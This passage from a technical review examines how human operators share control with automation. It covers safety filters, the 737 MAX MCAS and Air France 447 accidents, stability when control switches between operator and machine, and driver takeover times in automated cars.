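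As in the earlier example of the car and the tree, the VISTA filter avoids this because the backup takes over completely at the edge of the safe set. Many robotic assistants have no such rule and instead set their share of control by their confidence in their estimate of the operator's goal, or by how closely their commands match the operator's.

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, apply the safety check after combining the operator's target for the robot's hand with the assistant's. Their system then finds the joint angles that come closest to the combined target while satisfying a barrier condition on the distance between the robot and each obstacle.

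Ten people used virtual reality to control a simulated arm, which had to put three cubes in a basket without hitting the clutter around them. Each person made five attempts in each of six conditions. An assistant helped to guide the arm in three of the conditions but not in the other three. In each group of three, the system either ignored obstacles, treated closeness to them as a penalty it could trade against other aims, or applied the barrier condition.

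Assistance tended to cause more collisions when the system ignored obstacles or treated them only as a penalty. Among the assisted conditions, the one with the barrier had the fewest collisions, but the barrier without assistance had the fewest overall. Guler and colleagues describe these results as trends because ten people were too few for firm comparisons. The results still suggest that an assistant can make a cluttered task more dangerous even when it aims at a sensible target.

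Checking the mixture did not prevent every collision. Guler and colleagues also ran each method 40 times on fixed paths without a human operator. Moving a tool through a shelf produced an average of 44 collisions with no avoidance, 19 with a penalty for closeness and 17 with the barrier condition. Among moving obstacles, the averages were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1, respectively. The barrier condition led to shorter, shallower contacts than the penalty, but the joints moved more jerkily.

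The remaining violations came from moving in discrete steps and approximating the curved constraints with straight lines. The method also did not account for the obstacles' speed.

In theory, the racing filter searched for the smallest safe change to the driver's command, but in practice it also mixed commands. When Oh and colleagues let it search all possible commands, errors in the neural network led to poor safety, so they had it test 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the fallback command. It then chose the mixture closest to the driver's command that passed the check. Testing each mixture guards against the gripper problem only to the extent that the network is accurate. The limited search may miss a smaller change, such as a slight steering correction when the fallback would brake hard.

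### Sense of control

Drivers in the racing study felt significantly more in control with the smooth filter than with the override, although the smooth filter intervened more often. Drivers with the override felt less in control than they had in their first, unassisted session. The size and suddenness of an intervention therefore seem to matter more to people than how often it happens.

Unassisted drivers gave the highest average rating for control, but it was not significantly higher than the rating from drivers with the smooth filter. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter does not compromise the driver's sense of control. With fewer than 30 people in each group, a modest loss could have gone undetected.

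The unassisted drivers also rated a hypothetical AI assistant. Drivers with the smooth filter rated it as significantly more trustworthy and competent than the unassisted drivers rated the hypothetical assistant. Ratings of the override did not differ significantly from those of the hypothetical assistant on either measure. The override may have prevented accidents that drivers never realised they were about to have, while they noticed every abrupt correction.

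In the maze study, participants agreed more strongly that the robot "accurately followed my actions" when the filter was on, although the robot followed the joystick exactly only when the filter was off. They were probably judging whether the robot went where they meant it to go. Such ratings can be useful to a designer, but they don't measure how much of the command came from the person.

Preferences also vary between people. In the virtual-reality study, some participants preferred the arm without assistance or obstacle avoidance, others preferred the assistant with the barrier condition, and few liked the versions in between. Guler and colleagues suggest that people accept help if it prioritizes safety and leaves them in control, although the differences in the combined ratings were not statistically significant.

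### Reliance on the filter

Only the racing and maze studies tested people again without the filter. The table compares five of the trials on this point and on safety, sense of control and stability.

| Trial | Safety with the filter | Sense of control | Evidence on stability | Later performance without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 flights | Kept altitude and position limits; slightly overshot load factor | No ratings | Mild oscillation near the altitude limits | No data |
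| Lane keeping | Stayed in the lane | No ratings | No sudden jumps in sideways acceleration | No data |
| Racing simulator, smooth filter | Failure rate near zero | No significant difference from unassisted driving | Less jerky than the override | Slightly slower than the unassisted group; not significant |
| Maze | No collisions | Higher than without the filter | No data | Slower than people who had started without it |
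| Virtual robot arm | Fewer collisions than other assisted versions | No significant overall difference in ratings | Jerkier joints in runs without a person | No data |

A smooth, comfortable ride in a short trial is weak evidence that the control loop is stable, because a slow oscillation can grow without causing jerky movements.

In the maze study, people finished faster with the filter, even though the researchers counted only collision-free driving in the unassisted runs. Participants' comments suggest that they took more risks because the filter protected them. One wrote that with the filter, "I tend to choose more aggressive (and shorter) route". A designer who assumes people will drive as carefully with a filter as without one could therefore underestimate how risky their commands will be, which is an argument for guarantees that cover any command.

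The study also tested reliance on the filter, because one group used it first and the other started without it. People who used the filter first were slower when they later drove unaided, even though they had already practised and completed the route once, which should have made them faster. Starting without the filter did not slow people when they later used it.

Chaubey and colleagues interpret the slower times as a possible sign of reliance on the filter. People may have learned less about controlling the robot, or they may have become cautious once they knew that a mistake would cause a collision. Completion times alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Caution would be a sensible response to losing the filter, but a lack of skill would be a hazard if the filter failed.

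The racing study found a weaker pattern in the same direction. Unassisted drivers' average lap times improved from session to session. Both groups with filters were fastest in the second session and slowed down in the third, when they drove without them. They ended slightly slower than the unassisted drivers, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Lap times also included the delay after each failure, when the simulator returned the car to the track at a standstill, so they reflect accidents as well as speed.

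Participants in the racing study used a filter for only ten minutes, which is too short to show how months of use would affect a driver's skill. Oh and colleagues propose adding cues that coach the driver before the filter needs to act. The driver would then practice making the correction, and the filter would still act when the coaching failed.

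## How can the operator be protected from faulty assistance?

The filters in those trials correct the operator's commands and depend on the automation working properly. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights the automation was wrong, and the pilots spent most of each flight counteracting it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

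### The 737 MAX accidents

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and are mounted further forward. They tend to raise the nose when the wing already meets the air at a steep angle, which pilots call a high angle of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS responded to a high angle of attack by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. At low speed it could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack.

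Pilots can oppose such a movement by pulling on the control column, which moves the elevators behind the stabiliser, or by moving the stabiliser itself back with an electric trim switch. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review, FAA (2020), shows how a faulty sensor changed the control loop.

| Part of the loop | With a working sensor | With a reading far too high |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack reading | Falls below the threshold as the nose comes down | Stays above the threshold |
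| MCAS | Stops, then returns the stabiliser to where it was | Adds another nose-down movement, whatever the stabiliser's position |
| Pilot's trim switch | Overrides MCAS | Overrides MCAS, but releasing the switch resets it, and it acts again five seconds later |
| Control column | Holds the nose until the pilot has retrimmed | Can no longer hold the nose once enough movements have added up |

Lowering the nose no longer switched MCAS off, so the pilots provided the only working feedback. If each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by 2, half a degree remains each time, and after five activations the stabiliser is as far out as after one uncorrected activation. During development, Boeing had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than one because it assumed that pilots would trim each of them out.

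The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and used preliminary data to describe the sequence of events in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every movement, but only partly countered the last few.

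A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They noticed the stabiliser moving and used the cutout switches, which disconnect its electric motor. When the captain reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost at once. The captain disconnected it again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew could deal with the fault using existing procedures, and issued an emergency order that revised the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

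Four months later, the Ethiopian crew also used the cutout switches. But they had not fully retrimmed the aircraft first, so they had to keep pulling on the column, and the switches had also disconnected the crew's electric trim. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests the crew had reconnected the motor. MCAS acted again five seconds later and the nose dropped. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines had stayed at take-off thrust and that the crew found the nose-down trim increasingly hard to oppose until they no longer could.

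Investigators disagree about the pilots' part in the second accident. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, and French and US authorities criticised the report. The NTSB also found that the sensor failed because an object, most likely a bird, knocked off its vane. For the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. They include reliance on one sensor, a calibration error during that sensor's repair, the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training, and weaknesses in the crew's flying and teamwork that had already appeared in training.

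Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise when MCAS moved the stabiliser and promptly trim it out. The NTSB points out that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced this movement but left out the other effects of a bad sensor, such as a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Their flights show that the safety of the design depended on crews coping, though three flights are too few to show how often crews would.

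Boeing's redesign removes most of that dependence. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and it stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone. A separate monitor shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands from the flight computers. The limit on stabiliser movement is the change most useful to designers of other machines, because it lets the pilots control the aircraft even if the software is wrong.

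### How limits can drift with a fault

MCAS followed a fixed rule about when it could act and how far. In many newer systems the amount of authority varies, and engineers call the rule that sets it arbitration. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, write a simple version as

u = α·uh + (1 − α)·ua,

where uh and ua are the commands of the human and the automation, and α is the human's share, from 0 to 1.

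With a constant α, two controllers that disagree can reach a stalemate. Varga and colleagues simulated a person and a machine with equal shares of control steering the same object towards goals 0.6 units apart. Given how strongly each one corrects, the object should come to rest about 0.25 units from the person's goal, with both still pushing. To resolve the conflict, Varga and colleagues have the machine measure how strongly the two commands conflict and gradually adopt the person's goal, which it must already know.

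Other systems vary the human's share of control. *Flip Co-op* (2025) describes methods that adjust it according to the operator's workload, performance or trust, and notes that blending depends heavily on how well the machine predicts what the operator wants.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, identify a flaw in such rules. The system measures workload or trust while the assistance is running, so faulty assistance also changes the measurements used to limit it. Suppose a rule allows the assistance to change the operator's workload by at most 10% from a baseline, which is reset to the current workload every minute. A fault that raises the workload by 8% a minute never breaks the rule but more than doubles the workload in ten minutes.

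In simulations of an earlier method by the same researchers, the workload limits shifted as the assistance drifted steadily further from the right command, so they did not block the growing command.

### Comparing with an unassisted operator

Uzun and Yildiz's remedy is to calculate the limits from a simulation that the assistance cannot affect. It has four steps.

**1. Simulate the operator alone.** From the moment the assistance starts, a computer simulates the same operator controlling the same process towards the same target without help. Write x for the real state of operator and process together, b for the simulated baseline, r for the target and ya for the assistance. In their linear version,

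ẋ = A·x + B·ya + Br·r

ḃ = A·b + Br·r.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the deviation e = x − b:

ė = A·e + B·ya.

The target cancels out, so any deviation comes from the assistance. If the assistance stops, the deviation dies away, because A describes an operator who can stabilise the process alone.

**2. The filter limits the deviation.** It keeps eᵀ·W·e below a constant η². With the matrix W, this quantity measures how much the deviation would still disturb the operator's commands if the assistance stopped now. The quantity can't grow while the assistance is off.

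**3. The designer calculates workload limits from the baseline.** Uzun and Yildiz define workload as the square of the operator's command plus the square of its rate of change. They set limits above and below the baseline's workload, including a lower limit because an operator with too little to do may lose track of the situation. The limits must leave room for the deviation that step 2 permits. If the effect of that deviation has a constant bound M, the limits lie M/γ above and below the baseline's workload, where the designer chooses the constant γ.

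**4. Assistance filter**

The filter applies a barrier condition to each of the three limits and picks the permitted assistance closest to the machine's original output. Zero assistance always satisfies all three conditions, so the filter always has a solution.

In the water tank example, suppose an unaided operator would remove a tenth of any deviation each second, and the designer sets the deviation limit at 5 centimetres. A faulty assistant commands a rise of 3 centimetres per second. By the time the deviation reaches 5 centimetres, the filter allows a rise of only 0.5 centimetres per second, which the operator's correction cancels, so the level stops rising but remains 5 centimetres too high.

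By the theorem, a system that starts within the limits stays within them, whatever the assistance requests. The operator's commands always pass through unchanged. Earlier filters protected the process from the operator in a similar way, but their limits described physical failures such as hitting a wall. The limits here only keep the system close to what the operator would have done alone, so they don't rule out a crash if the operator would have crashed unaided.

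### The F-16 simulation

Uzun and Yildiz tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose pilot followed a moving pitch target. The assistance was a copy of the pilot model, so it roughly doubled the pilot's correction. It started after 10 seconds, either healthy or with one of four faults. The pilot alone had a root-mean-square tracking error of about 3.5 degrees. The table compares the error with assistance to this baseline.

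| Assistance | Error without filter | Error with filter | Time the filter was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen at a large command | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Reversed in sign | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

Without the filter, amplifying the assistance 35 times made the loop unstable. The error would have kept growing, so the 76.7% increase depends on how long the simulation ran. With the filter, the same fault left the pilot better off than with no assistance, because the amplified command still pointed the right way and the filter cut it to a useful size. When the assistance was reversed, the filter could only limit the damage, because reducing a command's size doesn't correct its direction.

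The filter also removed more than half the benefit of healthy assistance and changed its commands most of the time. Good and bad assistance both move the aircraft away from the baseline, and the filter limits that movement whether or not it helps. A larger η would preserve more of the benefit but also let through more of a fault. In these runs, most of the filtering came from the deviation limit, so the loss of benefit is mainly due to how tightly Uzun and Yildiz set that limit.

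### What the baseline has to get right

The test used only a simulated pilot, which was simpler than a real one. It responded with a gradual lag but without the crossover model's pure delay, and it never adapted. A real pilot might correct harder when the assistance becomes faulty. The aircraft would then deviate from the baseline partly because of the pilot, but the filter would attribute the whole deviation to the assistance.

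Disturbances have the same effect. The equations contain no wind, so a gust moves the real aircraft but not the simulated one. The filter might then reduce healthy assistance just when the pilot needs it. A strong enough gust takes the system outside the limits, where the theorem no longer applies. Uzun and Yildiz's model also omits the rate limits of the control surfaces.

The computer must also have data on the target and how it is changing. This is easy when a computer generates the target, as in a simulator test or on a programmed route, but in ordinary flight only the pilot knows the target. If the pilot turns to avoid another aircraft, the target changes, and a baseline that still follows the old one would produce the wrong limits.

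Uzun and Yildiz cite MCAS as an example of unsafe assistance, but their simulation doesn't show that the method would have prevented those accidents. All four simulated faults were in the assistance's output, while the MCAS fault began in a sensor. Their filter compares the baseline with the aircraft's measured state, which includes the angle of attack, so one faulty sensor could cause errors in both the assistance and the filter. MCAS's authority also did not depend on the pilots' workload, so drifting workload limits were not the problem. The limit on deviation is the more relevant part of their method, because it serves much the same purpose as the new limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser.

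### When switching off is not safe

The proof relies on zero assistance always being acceptable. If the operator can't stabilise the process alone, the deviation can grow after the assistance stops. Zero assistance may then fail the deviation condition, and the filter may have no solution.

The "pilot-only" baseline in the F-16 simulation still includes an automatic feedback loop that steadies the aircraft. Setting assistance to zero removes only the help added on top of that loop, so the simulation doesn't test whether a pilot could manage with all automation off.

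For some processes, human delay rules this out. Take the simplest unstable process, in which an error x grows at the rate a·x if nobody corrects it. An operator who responds in proportion to the error after a delay τ can stabilise it only if

a·τ < 1.

If the error's growth rate multiplied by the operator's delay (a·τ) is 1 or more, a correction strong enough to stop the growth arrives late enough to cause a growing oscillation. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the operator cannot stabilise a process whose error doubles in less than about 0.21 seconds. Responding to the error's rate of change as well lets the operator stabilise somewhat faster processes, but there is still a limit.

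In NASA's rocket tests, the pilots needed the adaptive gain when pitch was unstable, but it tended to make a normal rocket harder to handle, so neither "on" nor "off" was right in every case.

Whether an operator can safely take over when assistance switches off also depends on the operator's skill and the current state of the system. If the shared control that Dallas and colleagues tested switched off mid-drift, a skilled driver might recover, but a novice would probably spin. On a straight road at moderate speed, either could keep driving safely.

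Whether switching off the assistance is safe also depends on the state of the system at the time, as shown by the two 737 MAX crews who used the cutout switches. Switching off worked on the earlier Lion Air flight, but it left the Ethiopian crew with an aircraft badly out of trim and without the electric motor they would normally have used to correct it. A safe shutdown therefore has to happen while the operator can still recover and leave the operator the controls needed to do so. If an error doubles every second and the operator takes two seconds to respond, the assistance must stop before the error exceeds a quarter of what the operator can handle. An operator who has only been monitoring can take much longer to respond.

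Where no person could take over, a designer can replace "off" with a simple fixed controller that is known to stabilise the process. The filter would then limit how far the more complex assistance can move the system from where the operator and the simple controller would take it together. The F-16 simulation in effect does this.

The simple controller must keep working when a part fails, which affects how many sensors it needs. Two sensors that disagree reveal a fault but not which one is wrong. That is enough for MCAS, which can stop acting. A controller that must never stop needs at least three sensors, so that two good ones can outvote a bad one, or some other way to identify the faulty reading. Extra sensors don't protect against an error in the controller's own software, since every copy of the program would make the same mistake.

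## What can go wrong when control passes between machine and operator?

Passing control back and forth between the machine and the operator can make the process unstable, even if each could keep it stable alone.

### Switching between two stable loops

An example from Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, has two state variables. Suppose that a machine and an operator take turns bringing a process back to its target, where x₁ is the deviation and x₂ is roughly its speed:

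Machine: ẋ₁ = −0.1x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 0.1x₂

Operator: ẋ₁ = −0.03x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − 0.03x₂

The machine and the operator each behave like a damped spring, and the machine's spring is twice as stiff. Each swing is about 36% smaller than the last when the machine alone is in control, and about 17% smaller when the operator alone is.

Now let the machine take over whenever the deviation peaks on one side, and hand back as the process passes its target:

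1. Starting from a deviation of 1, the machine pulls the process back to the target in 1.1 seconds.
2. The operator takes over a process that is moving faster than the operator's own, softer correction would have made it move. It swings out to the far side, back through the target and up to a new peak on the first side, which takes 4.7 seconds.
3. The new peak is 1.10, and the machine takes over again.

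The swing therefore grows by about 10% every 5.8 seconds. The machine takes over when its stiff spring is fully stretched, which adds energy, and hands back control when the spring is slack, which removes none. The damping is too weak to absorb the added energy. Lecture slides from TU Delft give another example, in which two stable loops become unstable when a rule switches between them based on the signs of the two state variables.

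### How long to wait between switches

If enough time passes between switches, each loop can absorb the energy that the last switch added. In *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) use the term "dwell-time problem" for finding the shortest safe interval between switches.

A common answer gives each loop its own Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity from the adaptive control proofs. Two numbers then matter:

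- λ is the rate at which a loop's function decays while that loop is in control. If the loops differ, the slowest rate counts.
- μ is the largest factor by which the value can rise at a switch, when the engineer stops measuring the state with one loop's function and starts using the other's.

After an interval τ and a switch, the value is at most μ·e^(−λτ) times what it was. It shrinks if

τ > ln μ / λ.

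With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the interval must exceed about 2.8 seconds. For the two springs, suitable functions give μ ≈ 1.41 and λ = 0.06 per second, so the interval must exceed 5.8 seconds. Faster switching may still be harmless if it happens at other points in the swing. For quadratic functions, *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013) gives a formula for the smallest valid μ.

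*Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) proves that the interval between switches only has to be long enough on average. Any period of length T may contain up to N₀ + T/τ switches, where τ is the average interval and N₀ is a fixed allowance for short bursts. An operator may therefore take control, release it and take it again in quick succession, provided that a quiet period follows. With the numbers above, three quick switches could multiply the value by 64, and it would then take 8.3 seconds to decay to its original level.

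A minimum interval that is known to be safe isn't necessarily safe as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani show that the two springs are stable if every interval lasts at least 2.1 seconds. The intervals in the unstable cycle average 2.9 seconds, but they alternate between 1.1 and 4.7 seconds.

A timer that blocks further switching can enforce a dwell time, but Hespanha and Morse warn that a nonlinear process can diverge while the timer keeps the wrong controller active. For a shared loop, it makes more sense to let the operator take over at any moment and make only the machine wait before re-engaging. Waiting doesn't help if the machine's loop is itself faulty, as happened with MCAS and its five-second pauses.

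### The jump at the moment of transfer

The dwell-time argument assumes that the state does not jump at a switch, but the command often jumps. Suppose a technician holds the water tank's valve 40% open by hand while the disconnected automatic controller is calculating 70%. Reconnecting the controller immediately raises the command by 30 percentage points.

The controller's integrator can make this much worse. An integrator adds up the error over time so the controller can remove a persistent offset. If it keeps adding while the operator's command is in force, the total grows without affecting the valve, a problem engineers call windup.

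For example, the technician might hold the level at 1.5 metres for ten minutes while the controller's target is still 1.6. If each centimetre of error adds 0.01 percentage points of valve opening per second, the integrator adds 60 points in that time. After reconnection, the valve stays too far open until errors in the other direction cancel that total. This takes ten minutes with the level 10 centimetres too high, or two and a half minutes with it 40 centimetres too high, at the rim of the tank.

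The standard remedy is to match the controller's state to the operator's command before the transfer. While the operator has control, the controller keeps resetting its integrator so that its total output equals the operator's command. If the command is 40% and the controller's direct response to the present error is 10%, it sets the integrator to 30%. When the controller takes over, the valve starts from 40% and moves gradually. In Hespanha and Morse's design, all the controllers share one integrator at the output, so a switch can change how fast the command moves without making it jump.

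The manual and automatic commands must also match when control passes to the operator. If the hand lever stands at 70% while the automation is commanding 40%, the valve jumps when the operator takes over. To prevent this, a motor can move the lever to follow the automatic command, or the system can treat hand movements as changes from the last automatic value.

### How quickly drivers take over, and how well

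Matching the commands does not improve the operator's understanding of the situation. An operator who has been reading must notice the request to take over, work out what is happening and then act. The best measurements of this process come from conditionally automated driving, in which the car drives itself and signals the driver to take over when it reaches its limits.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%. An earlier analysis of 520 cases, cited in the review, found mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. In reports on 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the means for different manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10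 seconds.

Drivers get their hands back on the wheel in about the same time whatever the situation, probably because that movement is mostly reflex. They take longer to regain deliberate control when there is more to understand. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

Drivers also take longer to take over when the car gives them more time. When researchers allowed drivers 3, 7 or 11 seconds, their mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98 and 3.47 seconds. The mean is a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer.

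The operator's first input only begins the takeover. From studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 2.65 seconds for taking over and another 6 seconds of buffer. If the budget is much longer, drivers may treat the very early request as a false alarm. Knowing more about the situation doesn't reliably improve the takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) concludes that mental load and spare mental capacity matter more than situation awareness alone.

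*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from ordinary roads to show what happens just after a driver takes over from the car. The recordings cover 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The cars controlled speed and steering, but the drivers were responsible for watching the road and could take over without a request. The paper analyses 6,206 of the takeovers, leaving out those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

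| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Driver began braking or steering before the assistance disengaged | 65.6% of takeovers with either action |
| Lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five before | 78.5% of 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the one ahead |
| Average time to collision reached its minimum | About 1.2 seconds after disengagement, when the driver braked |
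| Conflict resolved within five seconds | About three-quarters of the closing cases |

Time to collision is the gap s divided by the closing speed c. It can keep falling even while the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the driver needs to brake only 0.42 m/s² harder than the car ahead to avoid a collision, but time to collision starts to rise only when that difference exceeds c²/s, or 0.83 m/s². Some of the 78.5% were probably competent responses that needed a second or two to take effect.

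The figures also can't show that the handovers made matters worse. Drivers often took over because the situation was already deteriorating, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done next. Still, some cases were serious. In 40% of the 323 takeovers that reviewers had identified as rapid approaches to a vehicle ahead, time to collision later fell below 2 seconds.

### Air France flight 447

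On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes, and the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer matched. Less than five minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders.

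| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying said "I have the controls"; the aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds |
| First 10 s or so | The pilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop in roll and also pulled the nose up |
| 31 s | The left speed display became correct again |
| 44 s | Roll was under control, and the nose had come down to about 6 degrees |
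| 46 s | The stall warning began to sound continuously; the pilot added thrust and pulled the nose up again |
| About 1 min | All three displayed speeds agreed |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returned; the aircraft had stalled and was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings ended |

This was an excellent takeover time by the usual measure, but the crew then controlled the aircraft poorly, and the BEA thinks surprise explains much of it. The crew noticed the disconnection before they noticed the wrong speed readings, and they got no clear message that the speeds were the problem. The captain had left for a rest about ten minutes earlier.

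The aircraft also responded differently because the flight computers, lacking reliable speeds, had switched from their normal control law to one without the usual protection against stalling. In roll, the stick now commanded the control surfaces directly, which the pilot was not used to at high altitude. The BEA attributes the roll oscillation to the pilot's large first input, made in surprise, and the time then needed to adapt. It could not establish why the pilot kept pulling the nose up, but the possible reasons it suggests include a focus on controlling the roll and an earlier wish to climb above the cloud.

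Later, the feedback became misleading. The stall warning stopped when the measured speeds became too low to count as valid, although the stall was getting worse. When the pilot finally made the right correction and pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The stabiliser had meanwhile moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there, so the effect of earlier commands persisted, as with a wound-up integrator.

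AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the causes given by the BEA, which include inconsistent airspeed readings and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The automation handed control to the pilots because it had lost information that they needed too, and it did so without warning.

### Calling the operator early enough

A better-designed system would see trouble coming and ask for help in time. Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014), developed a method for building such a controller automatically. They set four requirements:

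1. The controller decides whether it needs the operator from what it has observed so far.
2. It calls the operator only when necessary, weighing the risk of failure against the cost of human effort.
3. It calls at least T steps before any possible failure, where T is the operator's response time.
4. It operates correctly until the call and for the next T − 1 steps.

The designer uses temporal logic, a language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", to write the rules the system must obey. A program then treats the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. If the controller can obey the rules whatever the surroundings do, it needs no operator. Otherwise the program works out how the surroundings could force a failure and draws those possibilities as a graph.

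The program next removes every state fewer than T steps from failure. It then looks for the set of moves with the lowest total weight whose removal would cut off all routes from the remaining states to failure. The controller assumes that these moves will not happen, and a monitor calls the operator as soon as one does. The assumption often holds in ordinary traffic, where other drivers aren't trying to cause a failure, so the car can drive itself most of the time.

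In their driving example, car A must keep car B in sight on a road divided into squares. A third car, C, starts further back in the other lane and may pull up and block the view. Cars A and C can move two squares per step, and B only one. With T = 1, the program found three combinations of moves by B and C that should trigger a call, all with C moving up the other lane. C might never block the view, so some calls will be unnecessary.

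The value of T strongly affects the guarantee. Li, Sadigh and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, but a driver who has to regain awareness may need ten seconds or more. A larger T means earlier and more frequent calls to the driver, and the method also requires every failure to be at least T steps from the starting position. In dense traffic there may be no such starting position. The proof covers only the controller's part, so it doesn't show that the operator will handle the situation well after taking over.

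Later methods model the operator in more detail. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) includes the operator's changing mental state and trades effort against the chance of meeting the specification. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016) allows for imperfect operators, with a surveillance drone as its example.

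### Handing over, or slowing down first

No monitor could have given the Air France crew much warning, because the probes failed within seconds. According to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), asking a person to intervene is an option only in specific settings. The automation could instead continue in a reduced mode that is safe for a while, and give up control only when the operator is ready.

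Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s detects an obstacle 210 metres ahead that it can't steer around by itself. If it keeps its speed and asks the driver to take over, the driver has 7 seconds. If it also brakes at 2 m/s², the driver has 11 seconds, and the car reaches the obstacle at under 8 m/s. At 2.2 m/s² it stops about five metres short, so the driver has no deadline.

The reduced mode is a backup manoeuvre like those in safety filters, so it too must begin early enough and have working sensors and brakes. A car that stops in a fast lane also creates a new hazard.

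An aircraft cannot stop, but it can hold a steady attitude and thrust. Flight 447 had been cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and its speed displays agreed again after about a minute. Automation that held attitude and thrust for that minute would probably have given the crew time to understand the problem. That is easier to say in hindsight, because the ice might have lasted longer. Fixed settings also suit steady cruise better than a climb or a turn.

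Immediate handover is better when the automation is faulty or the operator is already acting. A driver who brakes should not have to wait for a computer to confirm that they are ready. The car can still monitor the gap after handing over control, and Wang and Zhou argue for continuing to assess safety while the driver's braking takes effect.

A reduced mode also has to detect when the operator is ready. Liang and colleagues rate steering and pedal sensors as widely validated for predicting takeover time, but describe attention-tracking cameras and devices that measure mental state as still emerging. A car can therefore detect fairly reliably that the driver's hands are back on the wheel, but much less reliably that the driver understands the road ahead.

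## What changes when the process is slow and the operator acts on advice?

An operator with plenty of time can still overcorrect. Suppose a technician adds more of a chemical to a large tank or dilutes it once a day to keep its concentration on target. Laboratory results arrive late, and each day the technician makes a correction equal to 80% of the error in the latest result. The table shows the error, in milligrams per litre, after an accident raises the concentration by 10.

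| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results one day old | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Results two days old | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |
| Two days old, counting earlier corrections | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swings shrink when results are one day old but grow when they are two days old, because the technician then corrects the same error three times before the first correction shows up in a result. In the bottom row, the technician allows for the corrections made since the sample was drawn, and the problem disappears.

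### The limit on delayed correction

Write x(k) for the error in period k, g for the fraction corrected each period and d for the delay in periods. Then

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−d).

Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, credit Levin and May with the exact condition for the error to die away:

0 < g < 2·sin( π / (2(2d+1)) ).

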